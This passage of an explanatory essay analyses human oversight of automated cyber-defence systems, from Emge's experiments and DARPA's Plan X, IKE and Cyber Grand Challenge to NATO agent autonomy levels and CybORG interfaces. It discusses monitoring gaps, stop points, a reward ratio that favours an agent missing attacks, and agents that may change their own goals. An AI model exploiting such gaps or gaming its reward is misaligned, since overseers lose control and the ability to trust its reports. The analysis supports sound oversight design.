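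Speed also limited what administrators could do. At setting 8, the median time between actions was 19 seconds on the iPad and 50 seconds on the desktop. At those rates, a 20-minute run allows about 63 actions on the iPad and 24 on the desktop. Emge found that iPad users began to fall behind somewhere between 75 and 100 alerts, while desktop users were overwhelmed at just over 45. Even a desktop user who judged every alert correctly would have left many unresolved.

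Setting 4 is therefore a doubtful remedy. Suppose the software resolved 94.4% of its alerts, as it did at setting 1, and people resolved 16% of theirs. If 85% of the alerts went to the software and 15% to people, about 83% would be resolved overall. (The same calculation for setting 5 gives about 75%, close to the measured 73.8%.) Resolving 83% would be an improvement, but nearly all of the gain would come from giving the software more alerts, and the result would still fall well short of full automation, so improving the desktop's interface was more important than adding another setting.

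### The failure that nobody noticed

At setting 1, the administrator only had to watch the expert system and report errors. Emge saw participants reading papers and talking to other people during these runs, even though each lasted only twenty minutes. In one iPad run, the expert system failed without the administrator noticing, and 67.5% of the alerts were unresolved at the end.

Emge cites this run as evidence of automation bias and poor situation awareness. Lost vigilance seems a better description, because the administrator stopped watching rather than accepting a bad recommendation. A clue should have been visible in the app's history panel, where red alerts would have accumulated with few white entries for automatic responses. Neither thesis describes an alarm for a failure of the expert system. Such an alarm would be easy to build, since at setting 1 any alert that stays open for more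 than about a minute suggests that something has broken.

Emge then removed the run from the averages as an outlier, which raised the setting 1 average to 99.3%. There were at most eleven iPad runs at this setting, so including the failed one lowers the average to about 93%, or lower if there were fewer runs. That is below the 96.4% at setting 5, so full automation no longer ranks first on the iPad.

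The removed run was the only reported one in which the supervisor had a failure to catch. Removing a run is reasonable when equipment breaks in a way unrelated to the question, but this experiment was meant to measure how well a person and an automated system defend a network together, and the person at setting 1 was there to catch this kind of failure. As long as the expert system worked, the administrator could do nothing and still get a nearly perfect score, so the other runs mostly measured the lookup table.

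A single failure is almost no evidence of how often supervisors miss one. Nor does it show that setting 5 is safer, because Emge reports no comparable failure there. The alerts left to people at setting 5 were mailbox floods and denial-of-service attacks from inside the network, which Emge says they could ignore without major consequences. An administrator already handling these alerts might notice sooner that the software has stopped, but might just as easily be too busy with them to notice the serious attacks it is no longer handling.

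### Small samples and a bundled comparison

The design called for all nineteen administrators to complete a run at every setting, but the published p-values suggest that the desktop comparison used only three runs at setting 1. The exact rank-sum test gives p = 2/84 (0.02381) when three results all rank above six others, and p = 2/165 (0.01212) when three all rank above eight others. Emge reports exactly these values for setting 1 against settings 6 and 8 on the desktop. The 94.4% for full automation therefore probably comes from only three people.

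The rank-sum test was also a poor match for the design because it treats the runs as coming from unrelated people, but the same administrators worked at several settings. A paired test could have compared each person with themselves and removed the effect of differences in skill. Emge made six comparisons on each interface without correcting for the number of comparisons. A standard correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and the desktop difference between settings 1 and 5 would no longer be significant. On the iPad, p = 0.38 from so few runs does not show that the two settings perform equally well.

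The evidence for a gap between the interfaces is stronger. For the alerts left to people at setting 5, Hannan reports p = 0.0003 and a 95% confidence interval of 59 to 86 percentage points. Skill does not explain the gap, since the desktop group averaged slightly higher on a self-assessment and short quiz (59 against 53). He also found that novices on the iPad outperformed experts on the desktop, but he acknowledges that the sample of four novices and three experts is too small to establish this.

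The results do not show which feature of the iPad app helped, because the app differed from the desktop in its map, recommendations, alert filtering and use of taps instead of typed entries. Emge said that the type of interface was not under test, and Hannan tested the two as complete packages. A third group using the desktop tools with recommendations added would have helped isolate the effect of the recommendations. The desktop was also a weak basis for comparison, since it was a set of free tools joined by a basic script window. Emge recommended repeating the work on the platforms that the military uses.

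The attacks were easy to recognise and made no attempt to avoid detection. All had known solutions, and the expert system always recommended a suitable one. An administrator who tapped the highlighted response every time without reading the alerts would have done very well. The iPad users' 94.7% could therefore reflect good judgement, accepting recommendations without checking them, or both.

### Extra actions as a measure of awareness

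Emge inferred situation awareness, rather than measuring it directly, from the share of their own alerts that administrators resolved and the number of actions they took beyond those needed to resolve alerts. For example, after the software blocked an address from which somebody was guessing passwords, an attentive administrator might also reset the password. Participants knew from the briefing that automatic responses sometimes needed such a follow-up, but most never made one. Hannan interprets this as automation bias on both interfaces. Emge thought the bias was stronger on the iPad because of its recommendations.

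| Setting | Extra actions, iPad | Extra actions, desktop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21, all by one person | 3, all by one person |
| 5 | 3, by two people | 30, by five people |
| 6 | 6, by two people | 14, by three people |
| 8 | 1 | 12, by two people |

Emge took the desktop column as evidence that setting 5 kept administrators most engaged. However, one administrator made 36 of the 59 extra actions on the desktop. The number of active people rose from one at setting 1 to five at setting 5, but this is weaker evidence if only three people did the first run and eight did the second. On the iPad, administrators made the most extra actions at full automation, where engagement should be lowest if his account is right.

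The count would be hard to interpret even with a larger sample. An administrator who understands the network may see that nothing more needs doing, while a confused one may reset passwords at random. At settings 6 and 8, people had too many unresolved alerts to spend time on follow-ups. The attacks also gave them little reason to follow up, and Hannan recommends more complex attacks in which the value of an extra action would be visible. Pausing a run to ask administrators which machines were under attack would have tested their awareness more directly. To measure automation bias, the researchers could have planted a few wrong recommendations and counted how many the administrators accepted.

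## Plan X: directing cyber missions from a visual map

Emge's administrators dealt with one alert at a time. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, wanted military staff to plan a whole cyber mission on a map, approve it once and supervise while software carried it out. DARPA announced the programme, Plan X, in May 2012 and presented it to more than 350 engineers and researchers that October, according to *Cyber experts engage on DARPA's Plan X* (2012). It invited bids in November with the notice *Foundational Cyberwarfare (Plan X)* (2012).

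Cyber teams then planned on whiteboards and large sheets of paper. The Center for Public Integrity's *Twilight of the human hacker* (2020) describes experts who drew up a plan, returned to separate computers running separate programs, and reported progress on handwritten slips. Almost every unit could recall a tired hacker who had leaned on a whiteboard and erased a battle plan. DARPA objected mainly to the pace of this "manual" work, because cyberspace "operates at machine speed, not human speed".

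The programme was to build planning and command software. DARPA's *What is the Plan X program?* rules out developing offensive technologies and leaves it to national policymakers to decide how to use the platform.

### From a map to a mission script

Military and Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA's Plan X program to define enabling technologies for U.S. cyber warfare* (2012) summarises the design in the solicitation. The network map shows computers as points and their connections as lines. Planners and operators work directly on this map. Operational units are the military's platforms on the network, and the capability set is the software tools available for the mission. A planner therefore chooses a place on the map, a unit to act there and a tool for it to use.

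Plan X also offered alternative views of the network because a geographic map hides how machines relate to one another, according to *DARPA's Plan X Uses New Technologies to 'See' Cyber Effects*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service. Salmond and colleagues cite a stricter proposal, in which command systems would ignore the physical layer of the standard seven-layer network model and show the other six.

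DARPA wanted software to convert the finished plan into a "mission script", a program that carries out the steps. One group of contractors would work on building plans and scripts, and another on the environment in which the scripts run. By 2016, according to the Department of Defense (now the Department of War), users could assemble a course of action from blocks, much as children do in the programming language Scratch.

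The blocks replace typed commands. Netstat, for example, is an old command that lists a computer's network connections. Plan X turned it into an app that gives defenders statistics on the machines in their area, according to the U.S. Army's *Plan-X harnesses collaboration, innovation to build mission command system for cyberspace*. *X Marks the Spot* (Bushman, Dillon and colleagues, 2017), an article by Army and DARPA staff, presents hiding complex tasks from the user as an advantage of the system.

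Planning with blocks is an advantage as long as each block's label is accurate and specific. A block marked "isolate" might cut every connection to a machine or leave one open for the security team, and an officer who approves the plan needs to know which. Engineers can test a block once and let many planners reuse it, but a fault in the block then affects every plan that contains it. The interface should let the operator open a block and read the commands inside, even if most people rarely do.

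### Estimating the effects before launch

DARPA also wanted to use established methods to quantify the potential battle damage from each plan, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA's Plan X* (2012). These estimates would let a commander compare two plans and choose one or reject both. DARPA's director at the time, Arati Prabhakar, said the aim was to make cyber warfare more manageable and controllable, as Defense Daily's *Goal Of DARPA's 'Plan X' Is To Make Cyber Warfare More Manageable* reported.

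The estimate has to cover the whole plan, since small risks add up over many steps. Suppose a plan has twelve independent steps, each with a 98% chance of working. The chance that all twelve work is 0.98^12, or about 78%. An officer who approved the steps one by one would see a 98% chance of success each time and might never learn that the mission had a roughly one in five chance of at least one step failing.

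The total risk is also less useful without a breakdown by step. A 22% risk of failure is acceptable if the likely failure is a late report, but perhaps not if it is a hospital's network going down. The display therefore needs to show which steps contribute most to the risk and what happens if each one fails.

### One approval and the autopilot comparison

DARPA's August 2012 announcement, quoted by Route Fifty, described a mission script that would run through a "human-on-the-loop interface" and compared this to the autopilot of a modern aircraft. The plan cannot start without a person's approval, so the person is in the loop at that stage and on the loop for the actions that follow.

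An intruder might, for example, reach the finance network of a military base. The defensive mission is to save the login records, reset the administrators' passwords, isolate five machines, reinstall their software from copies believed to be clean and reconnect them. If the officer on duty has to approve each action, they see the results of each step before approving the next. If they approve the whole mission once, they see the full sequence and can notice that isolating all five machines together would halt payroll, which is easy to miss in separate requests. But they have no results yet, so they approve the reinstallation before anyone knows whether the copies are clean.

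The comparison with an autopilot holds in normal operation, when a pilot sets a course, watches the autopilot follow it, and can take over. It is weaker once something goes wrong. An autopilot constantly measures heading and height and corrects any drift, while a script works through separate steps, some of them irreversible. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot still has a flying aircraft and working controls, but an operator who stops the script after the third step has five machines offline and must first find out what state they are in. Some operators may also be unable to finish the job by hand, since the interface was designed so that they would not need the commands.

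The points at which the script returns control to a person therefore matter. Route Fifty and Military and Aerospace Electronics both describe the mission script, but neither lists these points. On the finance network, the script could sensibly return control just before the reinstallation, because reinstalling erases any evidence still on the machines. It should also stop if it needs to touch a machine outside the approved scope, or if the estimated damage rises above the level the officer accepted.

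### When the network no longer matches the plan

Plans normally do not match the network. Salmond and colleagues write that defensive teams rarely find a network in its nominal configuration, and that small changes these teams make can cut off critical services or permanently destroy data. They conclude that operators have limited scope for comprehensive planning and cannot expect their plans to be robust.

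Suppose the officer approves the finance plan on Monday evening. Overnight a disk fails, and a technician moves the base's login service onto one of the five machines. If the script checks only the machine's address, it will isolate the machine and lock out everyone on the base, whereas a script that also checks the machine's role can stop before doing so.

At that point, the operator needs more information than "Step 3 failed." The screen should show that the plan was based on an ordinary workstation, that the machine now handles logins, and when the latest reading was taken. It should also show that the passwords are already reset, that two machines are offline, and what the consequences of a delay would be. The operator can then choose whether to skip the machine, wait or roll back. The original damage estimate no longer applies, so the screen should mark it as out of date until the software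 calculates a new one.

Checks in the script catch only the changes that its designers thought of. The map can help operators spot others by highlighting everything that has changed on the plan's machines since approval. It should also show how old its data is, because a machine whose sensor has stopped reporting will look unchanged even if it has changed.

Steps that appear to succeed can also mislead the operator. Salmond and colleagues note that the effects of a cyber operation are difficult to assess, and that without this feedback a commander struggles to control what follows. The interface should therefore distinguish "command sent" from "effect confirmed", and the script should not rely on unconfirmed steps.

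The operator may lack permission to change the plan. Under an order that President Obama signed in October 2012, Cyber Command needed high-level White House meetings before it could attack, according to the Center for Public Integrity. President Trump replaced the order in September 2018 and reportedly let the defence secretary approve certain operations without higher approval. Even so, the person who approved a plan may be several ranks above the operator and asleep when the script stops. The approval should state which changes the operator may make alone, such as leaving out a machine, and which require a new decision.

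The action record has to cover the plan as well as the separate actions. An investigator would need the approved version, the map and estimate on screen at the time, and every later departure from the plan, including who accepted it. Otherwise the record would show that a mission was authorised and a base was locked out, but not how the two were connected.

### From Plan X to Project IKE

Early work on Plan X focused on the display. DVIDS describes a 55-inch touch table where several people could plan missions together, a digital version of the sand tables on which armies once planned battles. Jeff Karrels of Two Six Labs, which built much of the system, told the Center for Public Integrity that for the first couple of years the team would have considered a keyboard and mouse a failure. The researchers also tried hand gestures and three-dimensional projections.

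Enthusiasm for these displays faded, and the team turned to connecting programs the military already owned so that they could run in quick succession on one computer. In 2015 Edward Cardon, the general in charge of the Army's cyber forces, pressed DARPA's programme manager, Frank Pound, to make the project more ambitious again. Cardon wanted a platform that coordinated all cyber operations and helped decide which attacks might work. Lopez (2015) reported in *New Army cyber officers hack improvements into DARPA's 'Plan X'* that Army cyber officers spent a week that year helping to improve the software, and put the programme's cost at $120 million over four years.

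The Department of War announced that operators would use Plan X outside the laboratory for the first time in 2016, at the Cyber Guard and Cyber Flag exercises. DARPA planned to hand the system to Cyber Command in October 2017, according to DVIDS, but in December 2018 it went to the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which turns promising technology into usable tools. Inside Defense reported that the office renamed it Project IKE and developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory. Two Six Labs won a $95 million contract, and its president said IKE would use AI to recommend courses of action for defensive operations, according to Two Six Technologies' *Air Force takes ownership of DARPA cyber warfare program*.

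The new owner wanted the software to make more predictions. According to the Center for Public Integrity, IKE gives commanders one number for a mission's chance of success and another for the risk of collateral damage, such as harm to civilian networks connected to the target. Cardon, by then retired, said that IKE "categorized risk" in a way that gave him a good level of confidence. He had spent years asking for permission to carry out operations with little more than guesses to support his requests, and officials often refused. With IKE's numbers, commanders could persuade officials to approve operations that they would once have refused.

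It is hard to tell whether the numbers deserve that influence, because testing a 90% score requires comparing many such scores with the results. Suppose IKE gives ten missions a 90% chance each, but the true chance is only 70%. There is still about a 15% chance that nine or ten of them will succeed, which would make the score look accurate. Cardon recalled that the Obama administration approved only a handful of offensive operations, so there may be few results to compare. Exercises can supply more, but they take place on networks built for the purpose. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor, warned in the same article that people are tempted to treat a number as rigorous because a computer produced it.

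The table separates the aims from what public accounts describe.

| Feature | Stated aim | Publicly described |
|---|---|---|
| Network map | Show the network and its relationships | Touch table and alternative views, according to DVIDS |
| Prepared steps | Build a mission and convert it into a script | Block-built courses of action in 2016, according to the Department of War |
| Estimate of effects | Quantify damage from each plan before launch | Scores for success and collateral damage in IKE, according to the Center for Public Integrity |
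| Autopilot | Run the script with a person on the loop | IKE can run strings of programs automatically, according to the Center for Public Integrity |
| Team management | Coordinate all cyber operations | Demonstrated in September 2018 with mock data |

In the 2018 demonstration, Pound showed a reporter two screens with charts of each team, its members' skills and their past missions, beside a stream of network data. He demonstrated a way to organise people, but not how an operator would handle a script that had stopped halfway. The Center for Public Integrity gives no error rates for IKE's scores or measurements of how well operators supervise it. Its account of the system in use comes mostly from people who commissioned, built or championed it.

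Accounts also differ on when IKE entered service. The Center for Public Integrity dates its rollout to 2018 and says its data filled two of the three large screens in the operations centre that Cyber Command shares with the National Security Agency. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by C4ISRNET said the office was still developing the technology "for eventual operational use". ExecutiveGov's *Air Force, Strategic Capabilities Office Aim to Develop Cyber Planning Tool* (2019) relayed the same report. Both accounts could be true if Cyber Command was using early versions, since the developers sent it an update every three weeks.

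In 2020 the Center for Public Integrity reported that commanders did not yet let missions proceed without further human intervention solely because of a high score, but that doing so was "quite feasible". The Pentagon requested $30.6 million for IKE for 2021 and withheld all other details from its budget documents. The 2020 account does not show whether commanders have since allowed unattended missions, or what score they would require.

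## The Cyber Grand Challenge: systems that run without an operator

Plan X mission scripts ran with a person watching, but in the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), another DARPA programme, nobody could step in. It was a contest between programs that found security flaws in software, patched them and attacked the copies that their rivals were defending. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Their machines, which DARPA called cyber reasoning systems, stood on a stage behind an air gap, with no network connection to the outside world. According to the magazine Communications of the ACM, the only data link was a robot that changed Blu-ray discs, and the teams sat in a lounge beside the stage, "helpless to intervene".

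The argument for leaving people out was that they were too slow. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm took out 75,000 systems in under ten minutes, too fast for anyone to write and approve a patch. DARPA put the flaw Slammer exploited into the contest, and six of the seven systems patched it, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*.

### Decisions made before the match

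The final lasted 96 rounds, and in most of them each system looked after 15 programs. The blogger fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, pieced together the scoring rule from DARPA's documents. For each program in each round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch slowed the program or broke one of its functions. Security was 2 if no rival's attack worked and could drop to 1 if any succeeded. Evaluation rose from 1 towards 2 as the system's own attacks succeeded against more rivals. A perfect system earned 400 points per program. A system that did nothing earned 200, or 100 if a rival had a working attack.

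A patch could therefore raise or lower a system's score. Suppose a patch stops every attack but cuts availability to 0.9, and the system has no attack of its own. The patched program scores 0.9 × 2 × 100 = 180 points. If the chance that a rival has a working attack is p, the unpatched program scores 200 − 100p on average. Patching raises the expected score only when p is above 20%.

A human defender could make that judgement case by case, but the teams had to write it into software before DARPA cut off their access on the eve of the contest. David Brumley, who led the team behind the winning system, Mayhem, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them* that it used an expert system to decide when to patch and when to wait. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, adds that Mayhem produced several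 patches for a program and tested each for lost speed and functionality. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might leave the program unpatched unless it predicted an attack.

DARPA also set its own controls beforehand. It air-gapped the contest and ran all the programs on a custom operating system, so no mistake by a contestant could damage a machine outside the room, which was not true of some unattended tests in 2026. These controls made the contest less realistic. Dotterrer and colleagues note that the systems handled only predefined file formats and types of flaw, and that their methods did not carry over to varied software and networks.

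### Logs and replay after the match

Mayhem was only the presumptive winner on the night. DARPA still had to analyse the contest's data logs before confirming the result, according to MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon Bot Battle Shows How Computers Can Fix Their Own Flaws*. DARPA later released the data for every round, including each system's actions, scores, and hardware power use and cooling. A contest archive presents some of this data in a form people can follow. Its page on a program by Joe Rogers lists each attack's round, source, target and result, next to an analysis and a video replay.

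Using the released data, fuzyll calculated that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. That figure may be slightly too high, because some late attacks that failed against patched rivals might have worked on unpatched programs. Five of the seven finalists, including the one that actually placed third, scored less than that.

The record shows which patches a system submitted and when, but not why it held a patch back. To learn that, an investigator also needs the threshold and the estimate of p that the system used at that moment, and only the system itself could have logged those.

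### What Mayhem's team could do when it stopped

During the match, Mayhem's team could see the power use and temperature of its rack and that Mayhem was submitting work, but the organisers kept the scores secret until the end. Mayhem drew more power than its rivals, which the team took as a good sign. Brumley writes in IEEE Spectrum that the submissions stopped after round 40. The team concluded that the program had crashed and asked for a reboot, but the organisers refused.

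Accounts of the fault differ. Computerworld's *Mayhem wins 2M first prize DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge* reports that Mayhem was disabled for most of the last 30 rounds, while fuzyll says it was idle for about that long because it took too long to receive data. Judging by the scores, the fault seems to have started earlier. From round 38 onwards, Mayhem never scored more than an idle system would have, and from round 71 to round 94 it scored exactly the same as one. A crashed system and a running system whose work earns nothing would get the same scores, so Mayhem may have slowed down first and stopped completely later.

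Mayhem lost few points because of the failure. Based on summed round scores, it led Xandra, the eventual runner-up, by about 9,000 points after round 40, and it won by 8,006. Over the remaining 55 rounds it earned 150,818 points, compared with 151,200 for an idle system and 151,814 for Xandra. Mayhem still won because the programs it defended kept running while it did nothing, and its rivals gained little by staying active. Neither condition is guaranteed when a defensive system stops on a real network.

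So the team could notice the failure, guess at its cause and ask the people who did have control. It couldn't restart the program, read its error messages or tell it to drop a stuck task. Any way of doing these things had to be set up beforehand, such as a small separate program that restarts the main one after several silent rounds. But Mayhem sometimes withheld patches on purpose, and a restart would then interrupt a working system. A regular message with the number of programs analysed since the previous message would distinguish a deliberate pause from a failure. Power use wouldn't be enough to distinguish them, because a program stuck in a loop can also keep a processor busy.

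### HaCRS: the machine hands out the work

Mayhem went straight on to compete against human hackers and came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the next team's 73,368. The contest was not a clean test of an unattended machine because, according to a team member on ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, the organisers loosened the rules and let some people work on Mayhem. Still, the machines clearly struggled with programs that required some understanding of what the program was for, and did surprisingly well once people suggested inputs.

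*Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) describes a human-assisted cyber reasoning system (HaCRS) built around that observation. HaCRS extends Mechanical Phish, which placed third in the contest and looks for flaws in two ways. Its fuzzer starts from an input (by default the word "fuzz"), changes it at random many times, and keeps the versions that reach new parts of the program. When the fuzzer gets stuck, a second tool, Driller, traces the conditions in the code and calculates an input that passes the check the fuzzer kept failing. Neither tool has everyday knowledge, such as how a pizza is made. One test program takes pizza orders and expects the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. The automatic tools reached 19% of its code, and people reached 52%.

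HaCRS therefore sends people "tasklets", small self-contained jobs. In this experiment the job was always to type something that made the program run code no earlier input had reached. The screen had these parts:

- a short description of the program and the instructions
- logs of earlier sessions, with the user's input and the program's output in different colours
- suggested inputs, split into "educated guesses" taken from words in the program and cruder "brute force" guesses
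- a terminal for using the program
- a score for new code reached, and a list of messages that nobody had yet made the program print

Each tasklet also had a time limit and an abort button, because some of the remaining code might be impossible to reach.

The full test set was the 85 of the contest's 250 programs that had a text interface a person could use. Just over 300 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, took part, and they didn't need any knowledge of computing. Five computer science undergraduates worked on a random sample of 23 programs. Together, the experiments cost about $2,000 in payments to workers and produced 21,268 distinct inputs.

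| Who or what produced the inputs | Programs with a bug found | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 0 | 47.19% |
| Workers and students | 1 | 47.19% |
| Fuzzer | 28 | 42.87% |
| Fuzzer and Driller | 36 | 44.91% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52.38% |
| Fuzzer, Driller and people | 56 | 53.45% |

On their own, the workers explored more of a typical program than the fuzzer did, but found no bugs, because they used the programs roughly as intended. In a calculator program, they typed sensible equations. The fuzzer then altered one by adding a symbol nobody had tried, and the calculator crashed.

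When Shoshitaishvili and colleagues added the suggestions and other aids to the screen, workers produced about twice as many useful inputs for programs with an obvious purpose, and nearly three times as many for other programs, before they stopped finding new ones.

The rise from 36 bugs to 56 is large enough to take seriously, but some of it could be luck, because fuzzing is partly random and the table gives only one count per configuration. A comparison with a run where the workers' pay went to extra computing time instead would have been more useful. The configurations were also not fully independent, because the researchers reused workers' answers across experiments to save money.

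Unlike operators in the usual sense, the workers could not see the whole analysis, set its scope or stop it, and HaCRS never waited for their approval. If nobody answered, it carried on and found fewer bugs. HaCRS can use untrained strangers because it can check every answer by running it and measuring the code it reaches. A careless or malicious answer therefore wastes only a little time. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues suggest that people could later help to verify patches. That job is much closer to approval, and the machine has no equally simple way to check their work.

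### The AI Cyber Challenge of 2025

DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, again kept people out of the match but replaced the programs written for the contest with real open-source software in C and Java. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, reports 42 teams, seven of which advanced to the final at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2025. The systems found and repaired flaws, many of them planted by the organisers, often with the help of language models, but no longer attacked each other. Team Atlanta won. Together, the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43.

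During a round, the interface consisted of two programs exchanging messages. In *AIxCC recap*, the finalist lkmidas (2025) describes how the competition's server sent tasks and the team's system received and processed them. People had two kinds of control beforehand. Each team's budget for computing and language models, a five-figure sum per round, limited what its system could consume. The final also had three unscored rounds before the scored one, where a fault like Mayhem's might have shown up while there was still time to fix it.

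Outside a contest, someone has to decide whether to accept the patches. For open-source software, that person is the maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, who did not start the system and has never seen its settings. Virtualization Review's *AIxCC Find and Fix Flaws in Software Automatically* (2025) describes maintainers throwing out large numbers of poor bug reports that people had generated with AI and not checked. A system that runs without an operator can therefore create a lot of work for people who never agreed to supervise it. To be useful to them, each patch needs to include an input that triggers the flaw and test results from before and after the repair.

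### An agent whose operator is often out of reach

The contestants knew exactly when they would lose control and for how long, but military defenders often will not. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on a workshop that a NATO research group held in Prague in October 2017. One problem the workshop considered was a defensive agent on a vehicle, missile or soldier's device with a weak or broken connection. The operator may also keep the radio silent because a transmission can give away a position.

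The workshop's answer was to sort the agent's actions into four levels. The examples below are for an agent that protects the computers in a patrol vehicle.

| Level | What the agent does | Patrol vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Acts at once, perhaps without reporting, and the operator cannot override it | Blocks a device that floods the internal network |
| Routine with a default | Asks for an order, and follows a default known to the operator if none comes | Isolates the maintenance computer after two minutes |
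| Shared decision | Waits for outside information, with no default | Keeps the navigation system on until headquarters confirms that its position data is false |
| Delegation | Passes the job to another agent or a person | Asks the crew to unplug a device |

The levels are a proposal, and the report describes no trial of them with operators. They do show what each loss of contact will cause. An intruder who jams the radio could take the maintenance computer offline after two minutes and stall the navigation decision indefinitely. A cautious designer would limit reflexes and defaults to easily reversed actions, and assign any action that could strand the vehicle to one of the other two levels.

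The operator also has to set limits and an expiry time on the agents' permissions. Kott and colleagues give the example of network gateways that each learn to slow down when traffic from one source surges. In an emergency they may all slow down together, when people need the network most. Agents that cannot communicate cannot share a running count, so the operator has to divide any limit for the whole group in advance. If a convoy of twenty vehicles can tolerate ten isolated computers, ten of the agents are each allowed to isolate one computer and the other ten are allowed none. When the permission expires, the agent could fall back to reflexes alone until someone contacts it.

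### A status message in 24 bytes

Kott and colleagues ask for compact messages with just enough information for the task. They also ask for alerts that give the actions an agent has taken and their expected effects. They let the exact contents vary by mission. For the patrol vehicle, a message could look like this.

| Content | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Message number | 2 |
| Time | 4 |
| Version of the orders in force | 2 |
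| Agent's condition, including whether it is making progress | 1 |
| Latest action and its target | 3 |
| Expected effect | 1 |
| Isolations still allowed | 1 |
| Next default action and minutes until it happens | 2 |
| Shortened hash of the action record | 8 |

The total is 24 bytes, and a code proving that the message came from the agent might add another 16. The operator can tell from a gap in the message numbers that a message is missing. The version of the orders shows whether the agent received the last change. The countdown matters most, because an operator with one brief chance to transmit can use it to choose which decision to send.

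Under radio silence there may be no messages, so the operator cannot tell an agent that is obeying orders from one that has crashed. The operator can only set a deadline for the agent to report and treat it as failed if it misses the deadline.

An agent also has to decide when to interrupt a person. The workshop's sample agent, AGENTX, runs decoy servers and can send a "cry for help" to people or other agents. Part of the reward it learns from is the number of justified cries divided by the number of false ones. This ratio can favor an agent that misses more attacks. If there are ten attacks, an agent that calls for help in eight of them and raises two false alarms scores 8/2 = 4, while one that calls in five and raises one false alarm scores 5/1 = 5. The ratio is also undefined for an agent that raises no false alarms. A designer would need to subtract a penalty for each missed attack, and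 a larger one on a vehicle whose crew can respond.

### Reconnection

Suppose the patrol vehicle loses contact at 2:00 and reconnects at 6:00. At 3:00 the agent isolates the maintenance computer. At 4:00 headquarters, unaware of this, sends an order to install an update through that computer, and the order waits for the link to return. If the agent carries out waiting orders as soon as it reconnects, it may put an infected machine back online to install the update. Orders therefore need an expiry time and a condition, such as "only if the maintenance computer is online and clean".

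Before anyone issues new orders, the agent should send its record of actions since the last message that headquarters acknowledged, and headquarters should check it against the hashes it already holds. The agent's account of the vehicle should then be compared with readings from the machines themselves, because the crew may have replaced a device or restarted a computer by hand during those four hours without the agent detecting it. The operator can then keep or reverse each action still in force and renew any expired permissions.

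The agent may also have changed. Kott and colleagues want agents that learn while they work, and their definition allows an agent to modify its model of the world and possibly its goals and preferences. The agent that reconnects at 6:00 may then respond to an alarm differently from the version the operator approved at 2:00. The agent should keep a copy of its earlier settings so that the operator can run both versions on the night's events and compare their responses before letting the new one continue.

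## The MIT prototype: three interfaces for one simulated cyber system

Benjamin Wettstein, a US Army cyber officer, built three interfaces for one simulated autonomous cyber system as the technical part of his MIT master's thesis, *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations* (2025). The interfaces place the human in the loop, on the loop, and out of the loop, respectively. According to the abstract, they are a proof of concept that the same system can support different levels of autonomy. The abstract gives no results from trials with operators.

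All three interfaces run in the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG), a simulated computer network where programs attack and defend. In a profile published by the MIT Technology and Policy Program, Wettstein describes the interfaces as prototypes for working with autonomous software during offensive military operations.

### Why the thesis puts interfaces at the centre

Wettstein first looked at how armed forces had adopted earlier weapons, such as loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, and escort jammers, which fly with other aircraft and disrupt enemy radar. He found that the more autonomous and lethal a weapon is, the harder it is to integrate into military operations. He then examined two cyberattacks, Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Conficker, which spread through Windows computers around the world. He concluded that cyber operations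 so far have had low to medium autonomy and low lethality, which leaves a significant opportunity to adopt autonomous systems.

Two attacks are little evidence for that conclusion, and lethality is a poor measure of harm because a cyber operation can shut down a port or a payroll system without killing anybody. The autonomy rating also depends on how autonomy is defined. Stuxnet and Conficker were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, so nobody approved each infection. By Feng and colleagues' definitions, they had little agency but a lot of autonomy.

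The main technical recommendation is to direct and control autonomous cyber systems through safe and effective human-machine interfaces. Wettstein argues that interfaces are "not merely supporting tools" but the central technical mechanism for traceability, oversight and control. This is close to true by definition if an interface includes the permissions, the stop command and the log, because the operator has no other way to reach the system. The claim is too strong if "interface" means only the screen, because restricted credentials and a log on a separate machine still work when the screen fails. These safeguards matter most when no human is in the loop, because nobody is watching the screen.

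### How CybORG works

CybORG came out of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. TTCP has used it for four public contests, the CAGE challenges, in which researchers submit programs that defend a network. The simulator has "red" agents that attack, "blue" agents that defend and "green" agents that imitate ordinary users.

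*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes the second contest, in which one blue agent defends a small company network. The first part contains users' machines, the second contains important servers, and the third contains the critical operational server and three other machines. Each turn, the attacker can scan, break into a machine, gain more privileges on it or disrupt it. The defender can check the whole network for malicious activity, analyse one machine, remove known malicious files, restore a machine to a known good state, set up a decoy service or do nothing.

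After each turn, the blue agent receives a numerical reward and an observation, which is a row of ones and zeros with a fixed group for each machine. An operator could not read this row at a glance, so any interface has to translate it into machine names and alerts. The observation is also incomplete and sometimes wrong, because some attacks go unnoticed and green agents trigger false alarms. In the fourth contest, the unprocessed observation is more readable. According to *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025), it gives the previous action's result as successful, unsuccessful or unknown, then lists details such as users and processes for each machine.

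The reward is always zero or negative, so a perfect game scores 0. The defender loses points according to how much access the attacker has to each machine, and also loses points each time it restores one. The contest total is the sum of the scores against three attackers at game lengths of 30, 50 and 100 turns.

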